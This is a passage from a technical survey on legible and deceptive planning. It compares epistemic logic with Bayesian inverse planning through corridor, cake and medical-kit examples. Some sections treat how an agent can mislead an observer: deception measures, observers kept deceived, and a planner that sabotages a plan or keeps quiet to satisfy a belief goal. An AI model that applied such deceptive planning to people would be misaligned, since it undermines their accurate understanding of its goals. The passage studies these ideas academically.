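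Repetition also appears in the results of *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, in which Persiani and Hellström bring legibility to classical planning without a specialised search. They define a plan's legibility as how close the observer's goal probabilities are to certainty about the true goal. Since a plan should be clear early on, they calculate this after each step and take a weighted average.

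Their observer computes a ratio R, the cost of the best plan for a goal divided by the cost of the best plan that contains the observed actions. The likelihood is proportional to exp(R/τ), where τ is a temperature. After a turn west in the corridor example, R is 3/4 for A and 3/6 for B. With τ = 1 the belief in A is only 0.56, and reproducing the earlier 0.88 requires τ = 1/8. One extra unit of cost also changes the ratio less on a long journey than on a short one, while it changes a cost difference by the same amount on both.

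To find a legible plan, the program uses an existing planner to generate up to 200 different plans for the true goal. It scores each plan for legibility, subtracts a penalty for length and returns the plan with the best result. Persiani and Hellström tested this on nine domains, with ten problems per domain and four candidate goals. The table compares the chosen plans with the shortest ones when the observer sees everything. A value of 2 means the chosen plan is twice as legible or twice as long as the shortest one.

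| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, penalty 0.01 | Length, penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocksworld | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, plans in Blocksworld and Logistics grew to between three and six times the shortest length, because loops of actions kept raising the score. A penalty of 0.01 per action removed most of this excess in Logistics but left Blocksworld plans more than twice as long as necessary. With a penalty of 0.1, the planner returned nearly the shortest plan everywhere and gained almost no legibility. In Persiani and Hellström's results for intrusion detection, legibility did not increase when the observer saw everything, although they write that longer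 plans could always increase it.

They also separate the actor's model of the task from the model that the observer uses to judge it. In their example, a rescue robot has a map that shows obstacles, while its commander's map omits them. The robot calculates its costs on its own map and its legibility on the commander's, and takes a more difficult route over obstacles because that route makes its goal clearer to the commander. In the tests, they simulated less informed observers by randomly dropping between 20 and 80 per cent of the actions and their details. With 80 per cent missing and no length penalty, the legibility gain fell from 3.08 to 1.15 in Logistics but rose from 1.00 to 1.16 in intrusion detection.

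## What each formalism records about the observer

The commander in Persiani and Hellström's example works from a map that leaves out the obstacles. This mistake changes what the commander concludes from the robot's route, but it is not part of the probabilities the commander assigns to the goals. The designer has to supply it separately, as a second model of the task. In an epistemic model, the mistake would be part of the state, since every world the commander considers possible would have no obstacles.

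The table compares plain versions of the two formalisms on six properties of an observer. Plain DEL uses the ordinary product update. In plain inverse planning, a softmax observer sees every state and keeps a posterior over goals, as in the OAMDP.

| Property of the observer | Dynamic epistemic logic | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Built in: arrows between events, separate for each agent | Can add: probabilities of observations |
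| What it believes about the world | Built in, including false beliefs | Can add: a second model of the task, or probabilities for states as well as goals |
| How rational it takes the actor to be | Can add: preconditions worked out from costs | Built in: β |
| How strongly it believes | Cannot express; probabilistic DEL can | Built in: the posterior |
| How it takes surprises | Can add: a plausibility ordering | Partly built in: no goal ever drops to zero; can add a hypothesis for unlisted goals |
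| What it thinks others believe | Built in, to any depth | Cannot express in a posterior over goals; can add by making others' beliefs part of what the observer infers |

In their plain versions, both formalisms assume that an observer remembers every move it sees. Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, drop this assumption to model observers who stay deceived even while watching the actor. Their observer attends to one thing at a time, forgets older observations, and has a β that varies with how well the latest observation matched its expectations. They also use the posterior after each observation as the prior for the next. On a grid with six goals, this change alone leaves the observer favouring the wrong goal even after the actor has reached the right one. This happens because the likelihood already covers the whole path from the start, so updating the priors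 counts the early steps again at every later step. Masters and Sardina's limit on how close an actor can get to its goal while staying deceptive therefore holds only for an observer whose priors stay fixed. On the logical side, Engesser and colleagues rule out forgetting and say that a more realistic account would ultimately need degrees of belief.

Beliefs about the world can also come from other people. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, describe a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam, who cannot look inside, will expect chocolate unless a friend she trusts has told her to ignore the label. They object that Bayesian theory of mind, the line of research that includes inverse planning, generally takes beliefs as inputs and produces false ones only by restricting what an agent perceives. An event model can represent the friend's remark, but the modeller must decide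 beforehand whether Sam believes it.

### From probabilities to an order of plausibility

For any β, the posterior on A after a turn west is

P(gA | west) = e^(−4β) / (e^(−4β) + e^(−6β)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β))

The denominators of the two softmax policies cancel because the three corridors have the same costs for both goals, in a different order. As β grows, meaning that the observer expects a more efficient actor, the posterior probability of A tends to 1. But if the observer expects perfect efficiency, both likelihoods are zero, because an actor that always takes the lowest-cost route would never go west, whichever goal it has. Bayes' rule then gives 0/0, and the observer can draw no conclusion about the goal.

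In the limit, all of the posterior still goes to the goal with the lowest excess cost, however small the difference. A trip's excess cost is its total cost minus the lowest cost of any trip to the same goal. For the west corridor, it is 4 − 3 = 1 if the goal is A and 6 − 3 = 3 if the goal is B. For large β, the probability of going west shrinks like e^(−β) for an actor bound for A and like e^(−3β) for one bound for B. Both approach zero, but the second does so much faster that the posterior probability of A approaches 1.

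The same calculation ranks every combination of goal and corridor:

| Excess cost | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 0 | A and middle, B and middle |
| 1 | A and west, B and east |
| 3 | B and west, A and east |

This is a plausibility order like those in belief-revision logics. Before the move, the observer expects the middle corridor, because the most plausible combinations are there. After a turn west it believes A, because 1 is less than 3, and after a turn east it believes B. Since "A and east" stays in the order, the observer can still change its mind if a camera shows the actor arriving at A. The order handles both of the surprises that left the observer in the event model with no possible worlds, without needing a cutoff for which goals fit a move.

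The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic update in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* presents the mathematics behind this connection, which Baltag and Smets worked out in 2008. They treat conditional probability as basic, using a Popper function μ(S | T), which has a value even when T has probability zero. In the corridor example, the limit gives μ(west) = 0 and μ(gA | west) = 1. The relative priority of world w over world v is the probability of w given that one of the two is actual. The plausibility order ranks w at least as high as v whenever this priority is above zero. Baltag and Smets proved that the order and the original model satisfy the same formulas about knowledge and full belief. Conversely, any plausibility order yields such a model, with priority 1 for the more plausible world, 0 for the less plausible one and ½ for a tie.

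The order leaves out two things, one of which is the prior. If the observer initially gives B a probability of 0.9, then at β = 1 it still favours B after a turn west, giving A a probability of 0.45. A overtakes B at β = 1.1, and as β goes to infinity the prior makes no difference unless two goals have the same excess cost.

The order also omits the size of each difference, which matters when evidence accumulates. Suppose the actor enters the west corridor, returns unseen and enters the east corridor. The evidence from the two moves cancels out, so the posterior is 0.5 for any β. But if the observer keeps only the order after each move, Baltag and Smets's update rule gives new information precedence over a full belief it conflicts with, so the observer ends up believing B. To combine evidence from several moves, a designer has to keep the excess costs themselves and add them up.

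### An observer who allows for unlisted goals

The limit depends on the observer assuming that the actor has one of the listed goals. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. Its observer assigns probabilities to several models of the agent, which may differ in goals, costs or abilities, and to a further hypothesis, M₀, that none of these models is correct. Like Miura and Zilberstein's random type, M₀ makes all behaviour equally likely, but it normally starts with a lower probability than the others.

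This setup gives a common definition to measures that several of the same researchers had earlier sorted into a taxonomy:

- *Explicability* is the probability that some listed model is right, or one minus the probability of M₀.
- *Legibility* is the total probability of the listed models that have the agent's true goal, or the true value of whatever else it wants to communicate.
- *Predictability* is the probability the observer gives to what the agent will actually do next, averaged over the models.
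- *Deception* is higher the less probable the true model is.
- *Obfuscation* is the entropy of the observer's beliefs about the models.

Older definitions of legibility and explicability are special cases. Those of legibility in effect set the probability of M₀ to zero, and those of explicability include only one listed model. As β grows without limit, the result is the strict version of explicability, in which only optimal plans count as explicable. Setting β to zero turns a listed model into M₀.

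M₀ leads to the same conflict between legibility and explicability that Miura and Zilberstein found in their maze. In an example by Sreedharan and colleagues, an office robot can take a very roundabout route to show its manager that it is delivering coffee, not mail. This works only if M₀ has zero probability. They conclude that inexplicable plans are also illegible.

In the corridor example, including M₀ reverses the large-β limit. The table shows the observer's beliefs after a turn west, given prior probabilities of 0.1 for M₀ and 0.45 for each destination.

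| β | A, without M₀ | A, with M₀ | M₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As β grows, an actor bound for A becomes less likely to go west, while M₀ still gives that move a probability of one third. So an observer that expects great efficiency now takes the detour as a sign that it has misunderstood the actor. For M₀ to be a last resort, its prior has to shrink as β grows. For example, a prior proportional to e^(−2β) would place M₀ at level 2 of the plausibility order, between A at level 1 and B at level 3. The designer therefore has to decide how surprising an unlisted goal would be, in the same units as travel cost.

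The unlisted hypothesis also makes explicability depend on the actor's alternatives. If the building had a second middle corridor with the same costs as the first, the turn west would cost no more than before. But at β = 1, the probability of M₀ after the turn would rise from 0.20 to 0.24, because the actor would have passed up another good route.

The deception measure is cruder than the others. If the observer assigns the true goal a probability of 0.3, the score is the same whether the remaining 0.7 is on one false goal or spread over ten, so the measure does not separate misleading from concealing. An agent whose true model is not among those the observer considers also gets a high score just for behaving as expected. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest this could be called a white lie. They had run only preliminary user studies of these properties. Their observer sees everything and does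 not expect the robot to take account of her. They note that if she did expect this, she might forgive a detour as an attempt to communicate, but this would add another level of nested belief.

### Belief as a probability above a threshold

A more direct translation leaves β unchanged and counts the observer as believing g when it assigns g a probability of at least a threshold c. In the corridor example with c = 0.75 and β = 1, the observer believes A after a turn west, B after a turn east, and neither after a turn into the middle corridor, just as in the event model. A turn west produces belief in A whenever β is at least ½ ln(c / (1 − c)), which is 0.55 for c = 0.75.

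The translation fails when there are three equally likely goals and the threshold is 0.6. The observer gives each goal a probability of 1/3, so it gives a probability of 2/3 to the actor not having that goal. This is above the threshold, so the observer believes of each goal that the actor does not have it. It also believes that the actor has one of the three. These four beliefs cannot all be true. In possible-worlds logic, an agent that believes several statements also believes their conjunction, so this observer would believe a contradiction even though it has seen nothing unexpected.

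Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, because a person can believe of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem arises for any threshold c below 1 once there are at least 1/(1 − c) equally likely possibilities. Only a threshold of 1 always allows an agent to combine its beliefs. But a softmax observer that starts with some probability on every goal never reaches 1, so no plan could make it believe anything about the goal at that threshold.

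A lower threshold c is a particular problem for concealment. Under the translation, the strong concealing formula requires every candidate goal to have a probability above 1 − c, since the observer must not believe any of them to be false. With three goals and c = 0.6, each would need a probability above 0.4, which is impossible because the total would exceed 1. The formula therefore fails even when the observer is as unsure as it can be and an entropy reward is at its maximum. A threshold of 0.75 allows at most three goals, and a threshold of 0.95 allows at most 19.

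Beliefs of the form "the goal is g" are safer. Wang (2026), in *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic*, introduces an operator for an agent that has settled on one value of an unknown quantity, as when an attacker tries to infer somebody's income bracket. Wang requires the threshold to be above ½, so two values can never both pass. At a threshold of 0.6, an attacker who assigns probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15 to three values has settled on the first, whether or not it is correct. An attacker who assigns 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21 has not settled on any. Negative beliefs are still risky. At the same threshold, this attacker believes that the answer is not the second value and also that it is not the third. Together, these beliefs imply the first value, which has a probability of only 0.42.

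The threshold also discards the exact probability, which the observer needs for its next inference. Suppose one observer gives A a probability of 0.76 and another gives it 0.99. With a threshold of 0.75, both believe A. They then see a move that is 7.4 times as likely for an actor going to B. The first observer's probability for A drops to 0.30 and the second's to 0.93, so the first now favours B and the second still believes A. A planner therefore has to calculate with the posterior throughout and apply the threshold only when it checks the goal formula.

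Masters and Sardina's test for deception needs no threshold because it only compares the real goal's probability with those of the other goals. It never yields contradictory beliefs about which goal is most probable, but a lead of 0.01 counts as much as near-certainty.

### What a formula and a posterior leave out

An observer who assigns the goal a probability of 0.51 and one who assigns it 0.99 may satisfy a belief formula equally. The formula also doesn't specify how much extra travel a slightly stronger belief is worth. Suppose the building had a fourth corridor, further west, with a route of 5 units to A and 9 to B. At β = 1, entering it would raise the observer's belief in A to 0.98, compared with 0.87 for the old west corridor. If the goal formula sets a belief threshold of 0.75, the planner returns the old west corridor. If the threshold is 0.95, it returns the new one, even if the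 extra distance were a hundred units. A planner with a reward on the posterior chooses the new corridor only if the gain of 0.11 is worth the additional unit of travel.

A posterior over goals also omits some information about the observer. An observer whose belief in goal A is 0.5 may have seen the actor take the middle corridor or may have been looking away. Only an observer who was looking away has a reason to ask a colleague what happened. If two observers both have a belief of 0.88, the numbers don't show whether either knows that the other was watching.

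An observer's false belief about the world can also leave the posterior unchanged. Suppose the observer wrongly thinks that the middle corridor is closed. After the actor turns west, this observer gives A a probability of 0.88, as would an observer with the correct map, because the two trips through the west corridor still differ by two units. But the mistaken observer thinks the actor took the best available route, while the observer with the correct map has seen a detour. If the actor had taken the middle corridor, the mistaken observer would have had to correct its map, while the other would have found the move normal.

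### Probabilities inside an event model

A language that combines the two formalisms has existed since the 2000s. In *Dynamic Update with Probabilities* (2008), van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi add three kinds of probability to dynamic epistemic logic:

- the *prior probability* an agent gives to each world;
- the *occurrence probability* pre(s, e) that event e happens in world s;
- the *observation probability* an agent gives to each event that it may be witnessing.

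The last covers cases such as seeing a colleague read a letter that either accepts or rejects a grant proposal. A smug look on the colleague's face makes acceptance more likely but not certain.

The new worlds are pairs (s, e) for which pre(s, e) is above zero. If (s, e) is the actual pair, the observer's new probability for a pair (s′, e′) is

P′*o*(s′, e′) = P*o*(s′) · pre(s′, e′) · P*o*(e′) / N

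where P*o*(s′) is its prior at s, P*o*(e′) is its observation probability when e occurs, and N is the sum of the same product over all pairs. The arrows for knowledge change as in the ordinary product update.

Inverse planning supplies the middle factor, the occurrence probability. In the corridor example, the worlds are gA and gB, the events are the three moves, and the softmax policy gives the occurrence probabilities, such as 0.259 for west in gA and 0.035 in gB. An observer who sees the move clearly gives it an observation probability of 1. After a move west, the rule gives gA a probability of 0.88, as before. The separate presumed events are no longer necessary, because an A-bound actor has a small but positive chance of going east. The observer therefore still considers the actual world possible after a misleading move, but gives it a probability of only 0.12.

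Each agent still has its own arrows and can reason about the others' probabilities. After the turn west, K*a*(P*o*(gA) = 0.88) is true, which means the actor knows that the observer assigns probability 0.88 to goal A. The formula P*o*(K*a* gA) = 0.88 is also true, because the observer knows that the actor knows its own goal.

If the observer catches only a glimpse, the modeller has to be clear about what the observation probabilities mean. Suppose the glimpse suggests west with probability 0.7 and the middle corridor with probability 0.3. The product rule combines these numbers with the observer's expectation that most actors take the middle corridor, which gives west a probability of 0.33 and puts the belief in A at 0.62. Van Benthem and colleagues contrast their rule with Jeffrey's, which sets the new probabilities to the observed values whatever the agent believed before, so west stays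 at 0.7 and the belief in A is 0.77. The product rule is right if 0.7 describes the glimpse alone, and Jeffrey's is right if 0.7 already takes the observer's expectations into account.

The language allows numerical goal formulas, such as P*o*(gA) ≥ 0.75. Van Benthem and colleagues show how to translate any formula about the situation after an update into one about the situation before it. For the move west, "the observer will give A at least 0.75" translates into "the observer now gives A at least 0.29". An actor can therefore work out, before moving, the lowest probability the observer can give A and still be convinced by the move.

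The occurrence probabilities are the same for all agents, so they cannot directly represent two observers who expect different degrees of efficiency. For a similar case, in which nobody knows whether a speaker tells the truth or lies, Van Benthem and colleagues suggest making each event a pair of a speaker type and a statement. In the same way, an event could pair a value of β with a move, and observers could assign different probabilities to the same value of β.

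Unexpected observations can also still cause problems. If the policy is strictly optimal, west has an occurrence probability of zero in both worlds, so the model treats the move as impossible. If an observer is certain of gB and sees something that could happen only in the gA-world, N is zero. Van Benthem and colleagues then set all the observer's probabilities to zero. This observer believes nothing, not even trivial truths, whereas an observer without arrows in the ordinary event model believes everything. Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Goal Recognition*, also set undefined probabilities to zero, but they interpret this as the observer assuming that behaviour it does not recognise is not directed at the goal.

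### Epistemic formulas about inferred beliefs

Probabilistic DEL can include a policy but does not calculate one. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that calculates a policy in order to predict how people judge sentences about somebody's beliefs. A player walks through a maze to reach one of four gems. Locked doors may block the way, and their keys may be in closed boxes. The observer sees the player's moves and infers both the goal and what the player believes about the boxes. The likelihood is again a softmax, but it uses the player's expected costs given its beliefs, which may be false.

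A language model translates sentences such as "the player believes that box 3 is empty" into formulas, in which each epistemic word stands for a probability threshold. Ying and colleagues fitted the thresholds to human ratings and obtained 0.75 for "believes", 0.95 for "certain" and "must", 0.70 for "likely" and 0.20 for "might". "Knows" requires belief and truth. With these thresholds, a player who thinks a key is equally likely to be in any of four boxes would believe of each box that it does not contain the key. The mazes had at most three boxes, so the experiment does not show whether people would accept these four beliefs together.

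In the model, the player has a probability for each arrangement of keys, and the observer has a probability for each belief the player might hold. So the observer can be nearly certain that the player is unsure, which a single posterior over goals cannot represent.

About 200 participants rated sentences in 20 mazes, and their average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.76. The correlation fell to 0.10 when Ying and colleagues replaced the model's player with one who always knows where the keys are, and to 0.40 with one who moves towards the gem without planning to fetch keys. These figures show that a model without false beliefs cannot reproduce what people conclude about a player's beliefs from its movements. They don't show that an observer needs such a rich model to infer a goal, because they concern only judgements about beliefs.

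The player in these mazes is not trying to influence anyone, so the formulas describe an actor that behaves as if nobody were watching. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) presents memo, a programming language in which an agent's inference can affect its next choice. In one example, Zoe hopes to meet Ali in a bar. When she finds him there, she infers where he probably works, and the next day she picks a bar near his workplace. No single Bayesian network can represent this model, because Zoe's choice depends on an inference she makes within it. An observer-aware actor needs one more step of the same kind, because it would choose its bar with Zoe's inference in mind.

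## Epistemic plan recognition, which combines the two

Probabilistic DEL and the maze model of Ying and colleagues attach probabilities to worlds or beliefs. *Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) combines logic and probability more loosely. It represents the observer's beliefs as formulas of KD45 logic, without probabilities. The observer uses this logic to determine which plans the actor would expect to work, then compares the costs of plans and applies Bayes' rule to infer which candidate goal best explains the actions.

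A recognition problem contains the observer's initial beliefs, a description of each action, a set of candidate goals and a sequence of observations. Each observation consists of an action, some facts that hold right after it, or both. A solution consists of a goal and a plan that fits the observations. Each action has a separate description for every agent, so the observer can believe that an action has one effect and that the actor expects another.

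### Alice's cake

In the paper's running example, an observer watches Alice take a bus to a shop, buy a cake and carry a bag to her friend Eve's party. The candidate goals include having the cake at home, at work or at the party.

Suppose Alice also wants to surprise Eve. Her goal is then

at(Cake, Party) ∧ ¬B*Eve* at(Cake, Party)

and she hides the cake in a dark bag after buying it. To recognise this goal, the observer has to follow the plan through Alice's beliefs. Alice believes that Eve is at the party and doesn't yet believe the cake is there. She also believes that the cake is hidden, but that she and the bag are in plain sight. On arrival she therefore expects everyone at the party to notice her and the bag but to learn nothing about the cake, so she believes that she has achieved both parts of her goal.

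The observer concludes that B*o* B*Alice* ¬B*Eve* at(Cake, Party), a formula of modal depth three. An observer who left Eve's beliefs out of the model could only see hiding the cake as a wasted action.

### Ill-formed and incoherent plans

Alice may be wrong about what her plan will achieve. If she has the wrong address for the party, she will end her trip believing that she has brought the cake to the party, while the observer will believe that she hasn't. Shvo and colleagues call such a plan **ill-formed**, a term they take from Martha Pollack's work in the 1980s on inferring the plans behind people's questions. An ill-formed plan achieves the goal according to the beliefs the observer attributes to the actor, but not according to the observer's own beliefs.

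An **incoherent** plan fails from both perspectives. If Alice bought the cake and threw it away, the observer could not make sense of this as a plan for getting it to the party. A helpful observer would give Alice the right address if she had the wrong one, but if her plan is incoherent, the observer should suspect that its model of Alice is wrong and perhaps ask her what she is doing.

The corridor example can include an ill-formed plan if the actor mistakenly believes that A is where B is, and B where A is. It wants to reach A, so it goes east. An observer who knows about this mistake uses the costs the actor believes, 4 to reach A and 6 to reach B. With β = 1 and Ramírez and Geffner's cost-difference formula, this observer gives A a probability of 0.85 and expects the actor to end up at B by mistake. An observer who thinks the actor has the right map gives A a probability of only 0.15.

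### Adequate beliefs about the actor

The first observer's beliefs about the actor are **adequate**. This means that, for every candidate goal G and every plan that fits the observations, the observer's model predicts that the actor will believe G after the plan if and only if the plan achieves G according to the actor's actual beliefs. Shvo and colleagues prove that when the observer's beliefs are adequate, no plan that the actor expects to achieve a candidate goal is incoherent with respect to that goal. This is because an observer with adequate beliefs predicts the actor's expectation that the plan will work, so the plan cannot fail from the actor's perspective in the observer's model.

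Adequacy concerns only what the actor believes about its plans, so it doesn't guarantee that the observer infers the right goal. Several goals may fit the observations equally well, or the actor may be trying to mislead. If an actor with a correct map goes east on its way to A, its plan works from both perspectives, and an observer with adequate beliefs finds it neither ill-formed nor incoherent. But the trip costs three units more than necessary, so the observer gives A a probability of only 0.15. An observer who understands the actor's map perfectly can still be misled, because the cost comparison makes the keyhole assumption.

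### From observations to a likelihood

The algorithm turns recognition into a series of planning problems.

1. **Add the observations to the planning problem.** Each observed action gets an extra effect, a marker showing that it has occurred. The planner also receives two "explain" actions for each observation. The first requires the action's marker and the marker of the previous observation. The second requires the observed facts to be true, and sets a marker *p* for the observation as a whole. These requirements force the planner to account for the observations in order. The explain actions have no effect on the world or on anyone's beliefs, so deleting them leaves an ordinary plan that fits the observations.
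2. **Plan twice for each candidate goal G.** The first planning goal is B*a* G ∧ *p*m, where *p*m is the marker of the last observation. The second is B*a* G ∧ ¬*p*m.
3. **Compare the costs.** The cost of the first plan minus the cost of the second is Δ. Ramírez and Geffner's formula turns Δ into a likelihood, and Bayes' rule with equal priors gives the posterior.
4. **Choose.** The algorithm returns the most probable goal, breaking ties at random, and the plan for it that accounts for the observations.

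The planning goal is B*a* G instead of G because the actor only has to believe it has succeeded. Alice's trip to the wrong address therefore counts as a plan for bringing the cake to the party.

The following example, constructed for this reference, shows how an observer can infer Alice's wish for secrecy from plan costs. Suppose the observer sees her hide the cake, which takes one action and is her only way to keep it from Eve. If she only wants the cake at the party, hiding it adds one action to her shortest plan, so Δ is 1 and the likelihood at β = 1 is 0.27. If she wants a surprise, every plan must include hiding the cake, so the likelihood is 1. With these two candidate goals, the probability that she wants a surprise is 0.79.

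The published encoding would give a lower posterior. Ramírez and Geffner's markers switch on automatically, but here only an explain action can switch on *p*m, and the planner can leave that action out. The second call can therefore return a plan that contains everything the observer saw. For the surprise, Δ would then be 0, the likelihood 0.5, and the posterior 0.65 if the explain actions have zero cost. The ranking of the two goals stays the same.

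The implementation assumes an omniscient observer, whose beliefs about the actor are automatically adequate. It also excludes disjunctive beliefs, such as "Eve is in the kitchen or the garden". The algorithm can therefore handle an actor with false beliefs, but not an observer who is unsure what the actor believes.

### Tests with seven candidate goals

Shvo and colleagues tested the algorithm in two domains where the goals concern who learns what. In Grapevine, guests in a villa each have a secret, and one of them can walk between rooms and share secrets with whoever is there. The goals include leaving one guest with a false belief about what another believes. In Selective Communication, agents are in rooms along a corridor. One agent can move, and anything it says also reaches the neighbouring rooms.

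Every problem had seven candidate goals and required nested beliefs of depth one or three. The observer saw between 10 and 100 per cent of the actions in an optimal plan for the hidden goal. Three optimal epistemic planners, RP-MEP, MEPK and EFP, supplied the plan costs. RP-MEP was also run in a satisficing configuration, which accepts any plan that works, even one longer than necessary.

The table shows how often the hidden goal was among the most likely ones at depth one.

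| Problems | Optimal planners, 10% seen | Satisficing RP-MEP, 10% seen | Optimal planners, all seen | Satisficing RP-MEP, all seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grapevine, 2 guests, 3 rooms | 100% | 37% | 100% | 85% |
| Grapevine, 4 guests, 5 rooms | 89% | 33% | 100% | 71% |
| Selective Communication, 8 agents, 4 rooms | 85% | 33% | 100% | 78% |

The optimal planners produced identical scores on the problems they finished, and the scores did not change at depth three. MEPK exceeded its 30-minute limit on the larger Grapevine problems when the observer saw every action, and the researchers could not model those problems for EFP.

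The measure counts a tie for first place as a success, which inflates the scores when the observer has seen very little of the plan. In the smallest Grapevine problems, the optimal plan had only four actions on average, so 10 per cent of it is less than one action. A score of 100 per cent at that level doesn't mean that the observer could identify the hidden goal.

Satisficing RP-MEP did worse because it often returned needlessly long plans, which distorted the cost differences. A satisficing version of EFP usually found optimal plans anyway, and its accuracy fell only slightly.

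### A right and a wrong picture of Eve

A separate experiment tested the effect of adequacy. Eve, Alice and Bob are on a grid, and Eve needs help from one of the other two. Alice has moved without Eve noticing, so Eve heads for where she wrongly thinks Alice is. Bob watches, and every cell of the grid is a candidate goal. In one version Bob knows Eve is mistaken, and in the other he assumes she knows where Alice is.

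| Bob's beliefs about Eve | True goal ranked first, 10% of actions seen | True goal ranked first, 30% of actions seen |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 90% | 100% |
| Inadequate | 10% | 15% |

Both versions of Bob know where Alice really is and see Eve take the same steps. The mistaken Bob notices that Eve is walking away from Alice and may conclude that she is coming to him. The other Bob sees that Eve is taking the best route to where she thinks Alice is, and can tell her that Alice has moved.

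The 20 problems were designed around a mistake directly relevant to Eve's route, so they don't show how much inadequate beliefs hurt in general. Shvo and colleagues say a mistaken observer could do much better or worse than Bob, depending on how relevant the missing knowledge is.

### An actor that wants to be recognised

The division between logic and probability makes it hard for an actor to plan to have its goal recognised. The candidate goals are formulas, but "the actor's goal is G" is a hypothesis that the algorithm scores outside the logic, so an epistemic planner cannot take "*o* infers that the goal is A" as its goal. The nearest formula, B*o* B*a* atA, means that the observer believes that the actor believes it is at A. This becomes true when the observer sees the actor arrive, even if the actor got there by accident. Similarly, Alice can plan to hide the cake from Eve, because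 the cake's location is a fact in the model, but she cannot plan for Eve not to suspect a surprise, because the model does not include Alice's intention.

A designer could add goal atoms and matching preconditions, as in the corridor event models. Alternatively, the actor can run the recogniser on each plan it considers, treating the plan's actions as observations and checking which goal the observer would infer. With the recogniser of Shvo and colleagues, each plan takes two planner calls per candidate goal. With three corridors and two destinations, the actor needs twelve calls to find that it should go west.

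Persiani and Hellström describe the aim of legible planning as a nested belief, "R's goal is that [O thinks that R's goal is G]", where R is a robot and O its observer. But their program scores finished plans step by step instead of giving this statement to a planner, and each step needs a new planner call for every goal. In Blocksworld, where the shortest plans averaged about 15 actions, scoring 200 plans against four goals takes at least 12,000 planner calls.

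Those calls were to a classical planner, and epistemic planners can be far slower. In the Selective Communication problems at depth one, a single recognition run on a fully observed plan took 0.71 seconds with MEPK, 79 seconds with RP-MEP and 503 seconds with EFP. At these speeds, checking 200 candidate plans once each would take a little over two minutes with MEPK, more than four hours with RP-MEP and about 28 hours with EFP.

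MacNally and colleagues reduce the computation by calling the recogniser during the search and estimating plan costs. Their planning model has a variable whose values stand for "the observer knows that the goal is G", and the planner's goal is a constraint on the probabilities of those values. This nearly makes "*o* infers G" a planning goal, but the probabilities still come from the recogniser rather than the action descriptions.

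They found that computing the cost differences was the bottleneck. To estimate the cost of avoiding the observed sequence, their planner checks each point where the actor could have departed from it, adds the cost up to that point to an estimate of the cost from there, and takes the lowest total. When the plan grows by one action, the planner has to check only one new departure point. It took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds on average to choose each action.

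Shvo and colleagues write that their specification can accommodate obfuscation and legibility, but they don't develop a planner for either. They add that if the actor knows it is being watched, the observer may benefit from modelling what the actor believes about the observer.

### A goal about whether a plan will work

In later work, a belief about somebody's plan does become a planning goal. In *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2022) define a formula VAL(π, G) that is true in exactly the states from which plan π achieves goal G. They obtain it by regression, working backwards from the goal through the plan's actions to the conditions that must hold at the start.

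In their example, Bob is in a hall and needs a medical kit. He plans to go to room A and pick it up there, so VAL(π, G) is at(Kit, RoomA) ∧ at(Bob, Hall). Alice believes that the kit is in room B and that Bob thinks it is in room A. She therefore believes that the plan will fail and that Bob expects it to work. To resolve the discrepancy, she needs a plan that achieves

(B*Alice* B*Bob* VAL ∧ B*Alice* VAL) ∨ (B*Alice* B*Bob* ¬VAL ∧ B*Alice* ¬VAL)

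where VAL is short for VAL(π, G). In words, Alice must come to believe that she and Bob agree about the plan, whether they both think it will work or both think it will fail. She can tell Bob that the kit isn't in room A, which takes one action. She can also carry the kit from room B to room A, which takes four and makes Bob's plan work after all.

The formula can be satisfied in unhelpful ways. A planning system designed to convince a sceptical user that its plan will work could sabotage the plan so that both agree it will fail. Shvo and colleagues deal with this by adding constraints to the goal, for example that the system must still believe at the end that its plan will work.

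The same method works for beliefs about beliefs. If Mary wrongly thinks that Bob expects to find the kit in room B, Alice can correct her by telling her what Bob believes. In an earlier version of the work, *Explaining the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith have Alice find such disagreements by predicting Bob's plan. She uses an epistemic planner to find a plan that achieves B*Alice* B*Bob* G, then checks whether she herself believes that it would work.

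In one study, researchers gave 40 people incomplete and partly false information, and a virtual assistant then sent them messages with the information from plans of this kind. After the messages, the share of participants with a valid plan rose from 0 to 100 per cent, and the share who correctly predicted a teammate's plan rose from 5 to 95 per cent. Because the researchers had chosen what the participants didn't know, the study mainly confirms that the messages contained the missing facts.

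VAL can appear in a planning goal because the facts and the action descriptions determine whether a plan works, but they don't determine what an actor wants. In the corridor example, the west corridor leads to both destinations, so the observer believes that going west can achieve atA and that it can achieve atB. Making the observer believe VAL for the true goal therefore wouldn't help it identify the actor's goal.

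A planner could also use VAL for deception. The goal B*Alice* B*Bob* VAL ∧ B*Alice* ¬VAL is met when Alice expects Bob's plan to fail but believes that he expects it to work. This is already true at the start of the example, so Alice could achieve the goal by keeping quiet. Lying is not an option, because agents in the model can say only what they believe.

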